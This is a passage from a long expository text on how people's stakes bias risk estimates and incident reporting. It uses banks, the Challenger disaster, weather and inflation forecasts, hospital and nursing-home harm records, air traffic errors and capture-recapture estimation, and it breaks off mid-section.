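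This is about as close as field data come to the forensic experiment, because assessors with different stakes judged the same case. The main weakness is that the banks' capital was not randomly assigned, so a bank that is losing capital may also be losing good analysts. But worse analysts would be expected to make errors in both directions, and these errors leaned towards the lower capital requirement. The weaker banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in loan prices, which suggests they contained less information about the borrower.

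A bank can lower its risk estimate without falsifying anything, because it has to choose how to simulate losses and how many years of market data to use. Early in 2008, a bank that used three years of data would have included two calm ones, and would probably have reported less risk than a bank that used only the last, turbulent year. Both choices were permissible and defensible. Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026), in *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, collected banks' modelling choices by hand and found that reported risk varied systematically with them. Less-capitalised banks tended to choose less conservative methods. Banks with a less conservative simulation method reported lower market risk to the regulator, although their actual market risk was higher.

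The titles of two of these three papers call the behaviour strategic, but exceptions and modelling choices don't show what a risk manager believed. He may have known that the longer run of data gave too low a figure, or he may have tried several options and stopped looking for faults when he reached one the bank could afford. The bank studies are good evidence on the combined effect of motivated belief and shading, but not on how much each contributes.

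### The Space Shuttle

The best-known professional disagreement about risk involves a far larger gap, but there is much weaker evidence about its cause. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In an appendix to its report, he compared estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew on a flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at about 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

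The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011. NASA lost Challenger and then, in 2003, Columbia, a rate of 1 loss in 68 flights. The chance of at least two losses would have been about 39 per cent if the engineers' figure had been right for every flight, and about one in a million if the managers' figure had been. Two losses are too few to give a precise rate, but they fit only a constant risk between about 1 in 20 and 1 in 550, which rules out the managers' 1 in 100,000.

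So the managers were wrong, probably by a factor of several hundred or more, but it is much harder to say that their stake made them wrong. Nobody assigned people at random to be managers or engineers. Those who became managers may have been more confident to begin with, and they saw less of the hardware. Feynman suggested that the managers may have wanted to reassure the government and keep the money coming. In his other explanation, which requires no motive, they sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their own engineers.

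The engineers were not a neutral benchmark either. Feynman gathered his evidence after a Shuttle had exploded, when a pessimistic answer was easier to give and perhaps easier to believe. The engineers also disagreed about the risk of a main engine failure. Feynman reported that those at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put it at about 1 in 300, while those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put it at 1 in 10,000. Rocketdyne had an obvious stake in the lower figure, but it also knew the engines best.

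The case is also famous because the managers turned out to be wrong. No presidential commission investigates an agency whose managers are just as overconfident but whose programme has no accident. Murrie's experts and the banks in a syndicate entered the studies before anyone knew how biased their estimates would be, so their results do not have this problem.

### How much do readers discount a conflicted estimate?

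*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a possible conflict of interest changes the trust that economists and members of the American public place in research. Each participant read nine short descriptions of published findings and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned of a possible conflict of interest, such as a consulting fee from an interested company, and reported how it changed their belief.

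News of a conflict lowered readers' trust in a paper by 28 per cent on average. The researchers estimate that a conflicted paper is worth 39 per cent less to readers than the same paper without the conflict. The second figure is larger because readers already suspect that some papers are conflicted. As a simplified example, suppose a clean paper is worth 100 and a conflicted one 61, and readers expect 39 per cent of papers to be conflicted, the share the researchers found in the *American Economic Review* from 2019 to 2023. A paper of unknown status is then worth about 85, and news of a conflict lowers that to 61, a fall of 28 per cent.

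The size of the payment made surprisingly little difference. A $10,000 fee lowered trust by 37 per cent and a $1 million fee by 44 per cent. Control over the data mattered more. When a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the results, trust fell by 52 per cent, but when it waived that right, trust rose by 12 per cent. Barrios and colleagues think the small effect of the fee's size is hard to reconcile with researchers selling their results and fits motivated reasoning better.

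However, these figures chiefly measure what readers *think* a conflict does to research. If readers believe that a small fee biases a result almost as much as a large one, they may be right, but their belief is not evidence of it. The survey also told participants at the start that it was about conflicts of interest, which may have made them react more strongly than they would to a journal footnote disclosing one. And like the forensic experts, readers found bias easier to see in other people's fields than in their own. Economists who study competition between firms were more forgiving than finance specialists when an expert witness in an antitrust case wrote a paper on antitrust, but less forgiving when a financial consultant wrote about trading.

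A 39 per cent discount therefore cannot be used as a correction factor. An insurer who receives the ammonia engineer's estimate of 4 per cent can learn from the discount that other people would be sceptical of the estimate, but not whether to record 5 per cent or 10 instead.

Barrios and colleagues also checked their survey against evidence of actual bias. Pooling reviews published in medical journals from 1998 to 2023, they found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report statistically significant results that favoured the sponsor. In observational studies, where researchers have more freedom over whom to compare and how, the odds of a significant result were 22.4 times as high with sponsorship. The difference was much smaller in randomised trials. Companies may choose to sponsor studies of drugs that already look promising, which would produce some of the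 gap without any bias, but that ought to raise the success rate of their randomised trials as well.

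## When does a stake make risk estimates too high?

The banks in the last section gained from low risk estimates. A weather forecaster may have more to fear from underestimating the chance of rain than from overestimating it, because viewers resent getting soaked without warning more than carrying an umbrella they didn't need. Statisticians call this *asymmetric loss*, meaning that an error in one direction does more harm than an equal error in the other. Asymmetric loss can push an estimate up or down, even if the forecaster's beliefs are sound.

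### Same beliefs, different reports

Suppose two consultants with the same data and beliefs estimate what share of a large group of ammonia tanks will leak within ten years. Both think the share is as likely to be above 1 per cent as below it, so 1 per cent is their median. They see a 10 per cent chance that it is above 4 per cent (their 90th percentile) and a 10 per cent chance that it is below 0.25 per cent (their 10th percentile).

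One consultant works for the local fire service, which will blame her if the tanks leak more often than she estimated. Her penalty for each percentage point that her estimate is too low is nine times her penalty for each point that it is too high. The other consultant works for the owner of the tanks, and the penalties are reversed.

If the fire service's consultant raises her figure slightly above 1 per cent, the change is about as likely to hurt her as to help her, but the help is worth nine times as much. She should therefore keep going until the true share has only a one in ten chance of being higher still. At that point a further step has a 10 per cent chance of saving her 9 and a 90 per cent chance of costing her 1, and the two cancel. In general, if *u* is the cost per point of reporting too low and *o* the cost per point of reporting too high, her best report is the *x* for which

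P(true share < *x*) = *u* / (*u* + *o*)

With *u* = 9 and *o* = 1 this is 0.9, so she reports 4 per cent. Her colleague reports 0.25 per cent, a sixteenth of her figure, although they agree on everything about the tanks.

In the formula from the first section, the whole gap falls under *r − b*, the difference between what people report and what they believe. Whether it amounts to strategic misreporting depends on what the reader thinks the number represents. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, sets out the general theory and quotes an earlier observation that people asked only to "predict" something may report a mean, a median or some other percentile. A consultant whose cautious upper figure is 4 per cent misleads readers if she presents it as her best guess, but not if she labels it as an upper figure.

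The fire service has good reason to be cautious, but it can apply that caution when deciding how much protection to buy. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) derives the same rule for that decision. If each unit of protection costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, the buyer does best to protect up to the 90th percentile. A buyer who knows the consultants' full probability distribution can do this without anyone inflating a forecast. If the buyer receives only the 4 per cent figure, it may mistake that figure for the median, multiply it by four again and prepare for 16 per cent.

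### Rain that does not come

Weather forecasts are a good test because the outcome is known within days and people's responses to a forecast don't affect it. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared about 169,000 forecasts by the American broadcaster with the rain that fell at 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. The average chance of rain in the channel's same-day forecasts was 23.2 per cent, but it rained 18.0 per cent of the time. The low forecasts were the least accurate. When the channel gave a 20 per cent chance of rain that day, it rained only 5.5 per cent of the time, whereas most forecasts of 40 per cent or more were about right.

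Curry (2012), in *the weatherman is not a moron*, quotes testimony about the motive from an article by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver argued that people don't mind when rain is forecast and the day turns out nice, but curse the forecaster when rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice-president of the Weather Channel, told Silver that if its rain forecasts had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble".

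That sounds like a confession, but the data allow a duller explanation. Rose had also helped Bickel and Kim to understand the channel's software. Forecasters there did not type in a probability. They changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the underlying numbers to match. The program apparently treated all chances below 30 per cent as much the same, which could distort low forecasts without anyone wanting them higher. Staff also rarely touched forecasts more than six days ahead, so those show what the computer models did alone:

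| Forecast made | Edited by staff? | Bias, October–March | Bias, April–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | Yes | +2.9 | +8.6 |
| 7 days ahead | Rarely | −2.7 | +0.4 |
| 8 days ahead | Rarely | +2.6 | +9.1 |
| 9 days ahead | Rarely | +2.7 | +1.2 |

(Bias is the average forecast minus the frequency of rain, in percentage points.)

The same-day forecasts had a large summer bias, but the eight-day forecasts, which staff hardly edited, had an even larger one, so the same-day bias doesn't look like a concession to picnickers. Rose's remark is good evidence that the channel had a reason to leave the bias alone, but weaker evidence that this reason produced it.

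The bias also did not last. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined nearly 13 million forecasts from November 2008 to October 2010, leaving out same-day forecasts. For forecasts one to nine days ahead, the Weather Channel had gone from about 2.4 points too high on average in the earlier study to about 1 point too low, though its next-day forecasts in the colder months were still 3.2 points too high. A second private firm, CustomWeather, put the chance of rain too low at every range. A commercial audience evidently does not guarantee that forecasts will exaggerate rain, although Silver has written that "numerous commercial weather forecasts" do, according to Electronic Design's *Weather forecasting bests economic, seismic predictions*.

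The Weather Channel distorted some forecasts on purpose. It avoided giving a 50 per cent chance of rain because it believed viewers would take that to mean it had no idea. Bickel and colleagues point out that 50 per cent was more than twice the usual frequency of rain and therefore a strong forecast.

### Cautious central bankers

A central bank that fears inflation might prefer to forecast too much of it. Capistrán (2008), in *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts*, found that the US Federal Reserve's forecasts were systematically too low from late 1968 until Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, and systematically too high from then until mid-1998. He concluded that these forecasts were rational if the bank considered inflation above its implicit target worse than inflation below it under Volcker and his successor, and less bad before Volcker.

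He inferred the costs from the forecasts, but some ratio of costs will make almost any steady bias look sensible, so finding one is not very informative. Slow learning could also produce the pattern. Inflation climbed through the 1970s and fell for much of the next two decades, so a forecaster who always lagged a little behind would have been too low in the first period and too high in the second, whatever she feared.

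If the bias comes from asymmetric loss, it should also grow with uncertainty. Suppose better data lowered the fire service consultant's 90th percentile from 4 per cent to 2 but left her median unchanged. Her reported estimate would then fall to 2 per cent. Timmermann and Capistrán (2006), in *Disagreement and Biases in Inflation Expectations*, use this logic to explain why forecasters disagree more when inflation is high and variable. Forecasters who weigh overprediction and underprediction differently choose different percentiles, and those percentiles move apart as uncertainty grows. But forecasters who differ only in the information they use would probably also disagree more in those periods.

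A comparison with private forecasters, who do not set interest rates, fits the cautious reading less well. Chudik and Martínez García, in *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, compared 318 sets of Federal Reserve staff inflation forecasts from 1980 to 2019 with a survey of private ones. In the worst 5 per cent of overestimates, the staff were at least 2.63 percentage points too high and the private forecasters at least 2.61. In the worst 5 per cent of underestimates, the staff were at least 2.17 points too low and the private forecasters at least 1.60. If the staff had been especially afraid of underestimating inflation, they should have had fewer bad underestimates than the private forecasters. The figures therefore show little sign of a caution peculiar to the central bank, although the private forecasters may have been cautious for reasons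 of their own, and the period runs two decades past Capistrán's.

When inflation surged in 2021, people's forecasting errors had little to do with their stakes. The Chicago Fed found that households, professional forecasters and the central bank's policymakers all made large errors between 2020 and 2024, averaging about three times the pre-pandemic error.

Company profit forecasts involve a similar incentive. A company's share price may fall more when profits miss the forecast than it rises when they beat it, which gives the finance director a reason to announce a figure she expects to beat. Repeatedly beating the forecast could reflect deliberate caution or good luck in a growing economy. The size of the margin can't show which by itself, but an internal budget with a higher figure could.

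### Who gains from alarm?

Campaigners raise money by describing dangers, public agencies justify budgets with them, and companies sell protection against them. All three have a stake in high risk estimates. That stake is a reason to suspect that an estimate is too high, though critics often treat it as proof. Testing the suspicion requires comparing the estimate with an outcome or with a neutral judgement of the same case.

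By that standard, there is less evidence that a stake makes risk estimates too high than that it makes them too low. The best evidence for overestimation comes from the forensic experiment, where experts hired by the prosecution scored the same offenders as more dangerous than the defence's experts did. The bias in the Weather Channel's forecasts is well measured, but its cause is uncertain. Researchers seeking similar evidence on campaigners, agencies and sellers of protection would face at least two difficulties.

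Campaigners, like lawyers, choose their side, so they may have made high estimates before they had a stake. The dangers are also usually rare, which makes the estimates hard to check. If a company that sells leak detectors puts an unprotected site's risk of a leak over a decade at 4 per cent and the true figure is 1 per cent, a group of 50 such sites would have a 61 per cent chance of going the decade without a leak. They would have a 13 per cent chance if the company were right. Fifty sites without a leak would therefore be evidence against the company's figure, but not decisive evidence.

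An agency's stake may not even have a clear direction. A fire service that wants a bigger budget gains from a high estimate of next year's fires, but if the government also judges it on how safe the town is, it gains from a low estimate of this year's. (Critics accuse AI developers of both exaggerating and playing down the dangers of their systems, which a later section examines.)

### Warnings that prevent the harm

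A correct warning can look exaggerated afterwards because people acted on it. In an example carried by FlowingData, a site about statistics and data, Silver describes Hurricane Irene, which struck the eastern United States in 2011. Nearly all the National Hurricane Center's computer models predicted a fierce storm moving up the coast, and the center's warning led thousands of people to leave their homes. Many people, especially in New York, later dismissed the storm as a media creation. Silver thinks they did so largely because the forecast had been so good.

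Suppose an engineer warns the owners of 200 ammonia sites that 10 per cent of the sites will have a serious leak. The owners replace their valves, and four sites leak instead of 20. Her forecast will look five times too high when compared with the outcome, and the more closely the owners follow her advice, the more exaggerated the forecast will look.

Someone who did exaggerate fivefold can offer the same defence. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator could look at otherwise similar sites whose owners ignored the warning. She could also check the part of the forecast that the response could not have changed. An evacuation does not alter a hurricane's path or wind speed, so she can compare those with the forecast. Similarly, she can examine the old valves for corrosion after they are removed.

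Inflation forecasts are particularly hard to judge because a central bank that expects high inflation can raise interest rates, which tends to bring inflation down and make the forecast look too high. Some of the overestimation after 1979 might therefore be due to successful policy rather than excessive caution. Interest rates work slowly, though, so this would affect short-range forecasts less.

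### Outsiders can be pessimists

Research on the planning fallacy suggests that even people with nothing at stake can make inaccurate estimates. People usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take, but outside observers tend to overestimate the time for the same tasks. These observers have no deadline to meet or client to impress, but they may know less about the plan or give too much weight to the ways such tasks go wrong.

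Using an outsider's estimate to measure an insider's bias overstates that bias when the outsider errs in the opposite direction. If a job takes 50 days, and the worker predicted 40 and an observer predicted 60, their estimates differ by 20 days but the worker was off by only 10. An insurer who added the full 20 days to the worker's estimate would get 60, which is as pessimistic as the original was optimistic.

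### Predicting the direction of the bias

The sensible way to predict an estimate's bias is to compare what the estimator would lose if it proved too low with what she would lose if it proved too high. Other people's losses matter only if they have consequences for her. A bank that understates its trading risk can hold less capital right away, and the error may never hurt it, so its estimate will probably lean low, especially when capital is short. A forecaster's estimates will probably lean high if the public blames her for every missed storm but forgives every false alarm.

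The method used to score forecasts can penalize overestimates more than underestimates, which is easy to overlook. Gneiting simulated 100,000 forecasts of a daily asset value that swung widely. One forecaster knew how the values arose and always predicted the true average for the day. Another predicted 0.05 every day. The second had a much lower average percentage error, because a forecast that is too high can miss by many times a small outcome, while a positive forecast that is too low can never miss by more than 100 per cent. If a company ranked its safety analysts by percentage error in the number of leaks, it would reward them for predicting almost none, even if its managers wanted accurate forecasts.

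The rule is also unreliable when people apply it after seeing the forecasts. According to Institutional Investor's *For the Federal Reserve, the Economic Glass Is Half Full*, the central bank's policymakers overestimated economic growth in four of the five years from 2010 to 2014. For 2011 they forecast 3.7 per cent, and actual growth was 1.7 per cent. Officials who wanted to reassure the public would err in that direction, but so would officials who feared inflation, since faster growth tends to increase it. To test the rule fairly, a researcher has to establish the penalties for error before looking at the errors, using a source such as a pay contract or a regulator's penalty schedule. This is possible for a bank's trading risk, where the penalty for each extra exception is public, but much harder for a forecaster whose main penalty is embarrassment.

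## How complete are organisations' own incident records?

The organisation that estimates a risk often also keeps the incident records used to check the estimate. If a company puts its leak risk at half the true figure and records only half its leaks, the estimate will look accurate.

The number of incidents an organisation reports is the product of three things:

reports = true incidents × share detected × share of detected incidents reported

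Suppose a company that stores ammonia at many sites has 200 leaks in a year. Its staff notice half of them, and the company reports a fifth of those. Over the next year, it replaces old valves, installs better sensors and simplifies its reporting form.

| | True leaks | Share detected | Share of those reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 200 | 50% | 20% | 20 |
| Year 2 | 150 | 80% | 40% | 48 |

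Reports rise by 140 per cent even though leaks fall by 25 per cent, because detection improves by a factor of 1.6 and reporting by a factor of 2 (0.75 × 1.6 × 2 = 2.4). Anybody who sees only the report totals from before and after will think the sites have become more than twice as dangerous. A company that let its sensors break could make its sites look safer, because it would detect and report fewer leaks.

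The last share in the equation combines two steps, because staff have to tell their managers and managers have to tell outsiders. A share of 20 per cent could mean that staff pass on 40 per cent of the leaks they notice and managers pass on half of those. A stake can reduce either figure. It can also reduce detection without anyone hiding a leak, since a company that would rather not know about small leaks can decide not to buy sensors.

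To measure what is missing, researchers need a second, independent count, or *back-check*.

### Hospitals

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) is a report by the inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). It started with a random sample of 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008, all on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older and disabled people. A first screening identified 420 cases that might involve harm, and physicians read the records of those cases. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, ranging from temporary harm that needed treatment to death. The inspectors then asked the hospitals whether their own incident reporting systems contained these events.

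Hospitals answered for 293 of the events and found records of 40, or 14 per cent. They found records of only 2 of the 18 most serious events, which had killed or permanently disabled the patient. The true share of events recorded may be somewhat higher, because the records were two years old and the hospitals may have been reluctant to release sensitive documents.

The inspectors also asked hospital administrators why staff had not reported the other events. According to the administrators, staff probably did not regard 62 per cent of all the events as reportable. Staff missed some of these entirely, for example because symptoms appeared after the patient had gone home. More often, staff probably saw the harm but took it for a side effect, or saw no mistake that could have caused it. Another 25 per cent were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

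These explanations are administrators' guesses about other people, and an administrator would rather admit to confusion than concealment. But the pattern of omissions does suggest confusion. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. A hospital has no obvious reason to keep catheter infections out of its own records while recording falls. Safety training often focused on falls, but none of the 34 hospitals whose administrators were interviewed had a list of the events that staff must report.

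HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and concluded, in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, that hospitals often missed harm because they defined it narrowly. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the 770 patients sampled had suffered 299 harm events, and that 154 hospitals responded about 266 of them. The hospitals had no record of 49 per cent of those 266, and the inspectors could not tell whether they had recorded another 16 per cent. That leaves 94 events, or 35 per cent, that the hospitals had definitely recorded.

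Much of the rise from 14 per cent to at least 35 may have come from better detection rather than from staff becoming more willing to report. The second study explicitly counted other surveillance systems as well as incident reports, and hospitals had most often found the events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time. In the first study, nurses had reported 31 of the 40 captured events.

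Staff still did not consider 46 per cent of the missed events to be harm. TechTarget reports that they could not distinguish another 20 per cent from the patient's underlying illness. Even someone with no stake in the answer would find events in this second group hard to recognise.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined whether hospitals had reported the 94 captured events to outsiders. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the events, and they reported 5 of these. They also voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79, mostly to help others learn from them. Outsiders therefore received reports of 12 of the original 266 events, or fewer than 5 per cent. That figure is a minimum, because the inspectors left out reports to patient safety organisations, which are legally confidential, and counted "don't know" as "not reported".

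The hospitals had already recorded the ten events that they were required to report but didn't, so failure to notice can't explain the missing reports. HHS OIG thought that confusion about the rules had probably contributed. One hospital did not report an infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but the inspectors' physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission. That mistake favoured the hospital, as a motivated bias would. But honest confusion should also lead hospitals to report infections that the rules don't cover, so counting mistakes in both directions would be a better test than one example. Fifteen events are also too few to show how often hospitals ignore the rules.

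### Nursing homes

Nursing homes leave many serious falls out of their records, even though a broken hip is harder to overlook than a side effect in a hospital. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) used hospital bills to identify 42,236 falls between July 2022 and June 2023 that seriously injured a Medicare-enrolled resident and put them in hospital. Homes must record any falls in an assessment whenever a resident goes into hospital, but they left out 18,369 of these falls, or 43 per cent. An earlier check found that care agencies treating people at home had not accurately reported 55 per cent of serious falls, according to HHS OIG (2026).

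Nursing homes have a stake in these assessments because the government uses them to calculate each home's rate of serious falls, which it publishes on a website for families choosing a home. The rate for long-stay residents also affects the home's star rating.

Some of the results seem to reflect that stake. For-profit homes left out 45 per cent of the falls, non-profit homes 39 per cent and government homes 33 per cent. Homes with published fall rates of 2 per cent or less left out almost two-thirds, compared with about one-third at homes with rates of 5 per cent or more. One five-star home in New York had 13 of these falls and reported 3.

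However, omissions would be linked to lower published rates whatever their cause. Suppose two homes each have 100 long-stay residents, six of whom have a serious fall. If staff at the first home forget to record four of the falls, it publishes a rate of 2 per cent. If staff at the second forget two, it publishes a rate of 4 per cent. The first home looks safer, even if nobody there has ever seen the website. The inspectors were right to conclude that low published rates are misleading, but the pattern can't show whether the omissions were deliberate.

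The difference between for-profit and other homes is better evidence that a financial stake affects reporting, but it is smaller than some differences with no obvious connection to profit. For example, homes outside rural areas left out 48 per cent of falls, compared with 31 per cent for rural homes. If for-profit homes are less often rural, location could explain part of the difference between for-profit and other homes.

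Homes left out 27 per cent of falls by long-stay residents and 54 per cent of those by short-stay residents. This difference is harder to explain by ratings alone, because only the long-stay fall rate counts towards the stars, which gives homes more reason to leave out long-stay falls. Staff may know long-stay residents better. The method of matching records may also have exaggerated the short-stay figure, because it counted someone as a resident if the home had discharged them within a day of the hospital admission. That would seem to include people who fell the day after going home.

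The failure therefore seems to have been mainly in the homes' reporting. Most of these homes must have known that the resident had gone to hospital, even if some did not learn how serious the injury was, and they still did not report the fall to the government. But the bills and assessments don't show who decided what, and HHS OIG did not try to determine why the homes had left the falls out.

### Workplaces

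Injured workers often leave a second record when they claim for treatment or lost pay. Glazner, Borgerding, Lowery and colleagues used such claims to study 433 companies that built Denver International Airport. The injury rate in the claims was twice the official rate for construction in that area. The comparison is indirect because the official rate also covered other building work, and an airport may be more dangerous to build than most projects.

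In 2008 Tahira Probst and two colleagues compared construction companies' own injury logs with medical records, which is a more direct test, and also found under-reporting. A gap of this kind combines injuries that workers never mentioned with injuries that managers knew about but did not log. Separating the two requires asking the workers. A later survey of 1,238 employees in 33 organisations did so, and found that the way supervisors enforced safety rules predicted how many accidents went unreported. At least some of the loss therefore occurs before a manager has anything to write down. (The next section examines why workers and companies keep quiet.)

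Employers can also record an injury in a less serious category. At the largest American construction employers, the rate of injuries that led to time off work fell by as much as 92 per cent between 1988 and 1999. But the rate of construction injuries that led to restricted duties rose from 0.7 to 1.2 per 100 full-time workers between 1990 and 2000. Building sites may well have become safer, but employers may also have given injured people light work instead of sending them home. Both changes would reduce the number of lost-time injuries, so counting only those injuries could overstate the improvement in safety.

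### Medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices generally have 30 days to tell the US Food and Drug Administration about a death, serious injury or malfunction they learn of. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) examined more than 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Of these, 13.6 per cent were late, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*. Manufacturers filed 9.1 per cent of all the reports more than 180 days after learning of the event, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). Late reports and those with missing or invalid dates together made up nearly 30 per cent, according to Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*.

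The delay is measured from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event, so it arises at the last step of the equation. The researchers started with reports that manufacturers had filed and had no second count to compare them with, so their figures provide no information about events that manufacturers never reported. They also had to rely on the manufacturers' own dates, and a company that recorded becoming aware of an event later than it really did would appear to have reported on time.

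Late reports distort trends. If 9 per cent of reports take more than six months to arrive, anyone who checks the database after six months will find at least 9 per cent of the most recent period's events missing. A device with a constant failure rate will then appear to have improved recently.

Three manufacturers filed about half of the late reports, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025). This suggests that the problem is concentrated in a few companies, although a company that files more reports would also file more late ones even if it were no slower than the rest. A company that reports late might be postponing bad news, or its complaints department might be understaffed. An editorial published with the study, quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025),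 called for active monitoring based on routine health records. Those records could provide a second count of incidents to compare with the manufacturers' own.

### Estimating what neither list contains

Medical records and hospital bills also have gaps. *Capture–recapture*, a method ecologists use to count fish, estimates the total number of incidents from two incomplete lists.

Suppose the ammonia company's log contains 40 leaks and the local fire service has a list of 30. By matching dates and places, an investigator finds 12 leaks on both. The company therefore logged 12 of the fire service's 30 leaks, or 40 per cent. If it also logged 40 per cent of all leaks, then its 40 leaks are 40 per cent of the total, and the total is 100. As a formula,

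total ≈ (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different leaks between them (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves about 42 that nobody recorded.

The calculation assumes that leaks on one list are no more likely than other leaks to be on the second. This is often false, because conspicuous leaks, such as a cloud of ammonia over a school, tend to be on both lists, while quiet ones, such as a slow drip behind a tank, may be on neither. The next table shows how 200 leaks could produce the same two lists if the company logged 60 per cent of conspicuous leaks and 10 per cent of quiet ones, and the fire service listed 45 per cent of conspicuous leaks and 7.5 per cent of quiet ones.

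| | True leaks | On company's log | On fire service's list | On both (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 40 | 24 | 18 | 10.8 |
| Quiet | 160 | 16 | 12 | 1.2 |
| All | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The investigator again sees 40, 30 and 12, and again estimates 100 leaks, now only half the true number. Most of the fire service's leaks are conspicuous, so they make the company's log look more complete than it is. If she can tell conspicuous leaks from quiet ones, she can apply the formula to each kind separately and get the correct figures, 40 and 160. But the estimate of 160 quiet leaks depends on an average overlap of about one leak. If two quiet leaks happened to be on both lists, the estimate would drop to 96.

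Other faults make the estimate too high. If the investigator misses three of the 12 matches because somebody wrote down the wrong dates, she will calculate 40 × 30 / 9, or about 133. A site manager who has called the fire service may also see no need to fill in the company's log, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate in the same way.

The estimate is usually lower when the people who report incidents benefit from a low count. A manager who wants to keep a leak quiet will leave it out of the log and avoid calling the fire service. If he succeeds, the leak cannot appear on either list, and no calculation based on the two lists can recover it.

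The hospital and nursing-home studies depend on the same assumption. The hospitals' systems captured 40 of 293 events, or 14 per cent. Like the company's 12 out of 30, that figure covers only events that could be found, in this case by physicians using the medical records. Staff were probably less likely to notice harm that nobody had written down, so the hospitals probably captured less than 14 per cent of all harm. Similarly, nursing homes may leave out more than 43 per cent of the serious falls that don't lead to a hospital stay.

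### Air traffic control

American air traffic control changed how it both detected and reported operational errors within a few years. An *operational error* occurs when a controller lets aircraft get closer together than the rules allow. The centres that control traffic between airports had long had software to spot these errors, according to AIN's *DOT Report* (2013). Airport towers and the facilities that handle approaches and departures depended much more on their own staff to report them.

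The approach facility for Dallas–Fort Worth showed the weakness of that arrangement. In 2008 the inspector general's office of the US Department of Transportation (DOT OIG) identified 62 errors and deviations that the facility had filed as something else. The facility had blamed 39 on pilots and classified 23 as "non-events", meaning staff had reviewed them and decided the aircraft had kept the required distance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the system, had promised in 2005 not to let errors go unreported, but its oversight had missed the practice.

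The inspector general found that the misclassification was intentional, according to Quality Digest, and the FAA removed the facility's manager and assistant manager from their posts. This is stronger evidence that a stake in the results influenced the records than any of the health studies provide, because the misfiling was deliberate and lowered the facility's own error count. The events were already in the facility's files, so an auditor who checked only whether each event had a record would have found nothing missing.

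In July 2008 the FAA began a voluntary programme that let controllers report safety problems without punishment. Around 2010 it also introduced software to detect errors at towers and approach facilities. Reported errors rose 53 per cent, from 1,234 in the 2009 fiscal year to 1,887 in 2010. The FAA attributed most of the rise to increased reporting (DOT OIG, 2012). If that was the whole explanation, the true number of errors might have stayed the same or fallen, as in the ammonia example.

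DOT OIG's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) disputed that better reporting explained the whole increase in recorded air traffic errors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, thought that actual errors had increased as well, according to ISHN's *Report says air traffic controller errors, other incidents continue to rise*.

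The FAA's explanation can be tested against serious errors, which a change in reporting should affect less than minor ones because people are less likely to overlook them or keep quiet about them. Errors in which aircraft barely avoided a collision rose from 37 in fiscal 2009 to 43 in 2010 and 55 in 2011, while the total stayed roughly level after 2010. This suggests that flying had become more dangerous, but the numbers are small. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as that between 37 and 55 about 8 per cent of the time. DOT OIG said the reason for the increases was unknown.

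Another test is whether counts also rose at the centres that handle flights between airports. These centres already had automatic detection, so a similar rise there would be hard to attribute to new software, although the voluntary programme could still have affected their counts.

The voluntary programme also gave the FAA a second list of incidents. GAO's *Aviation Safety* divided the incidents that controllers reported to the programme in 2010 into those the FAA already knew about and those it did not. The incidents already known to the FAA are the overlap that capture–recapture needs. DOT OIG (2013) thought the voluntary reports indicated that more errors might be occurring than the FAA's own figures showed. But a total estimated from the overlap could be biased in either direction. A controller who knows that the software has caught her error has a good reason to report it and gain the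 programme's protection, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If controllers mainly report problems that the software cannot detect, the estimate will be too high.

Automatic detection did not produce a complete count either. The software raised an alert whenever aircraft seemed too close, and FAA staff then had to decide whether a real loss of separation had occurred. In 2013 they were reviewing only some of the alerts, so the number of confirmed errors still depended partly on how many alerts they had time to examine.

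## Why would an organisation report its own failures?

Some of the hospitals in the last section told outsiders about harm they weren't required to report, mostly to help others learn. Economists have also proposed two self-interested reasons for reporting failures. Outsiders may assume the worst of an organisation that stays silent, or the organisation may expect to be found out anyway.

### When silence counts as bad news

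Suppose five companies that store ammonia had 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 leaks last year. Their insurer knows these five figures but not which company each belongs to, and it charges each company according to the number of leaks it expects from that company. Each company can either show the insurer its log, which it cannot falsify, or say nothing.

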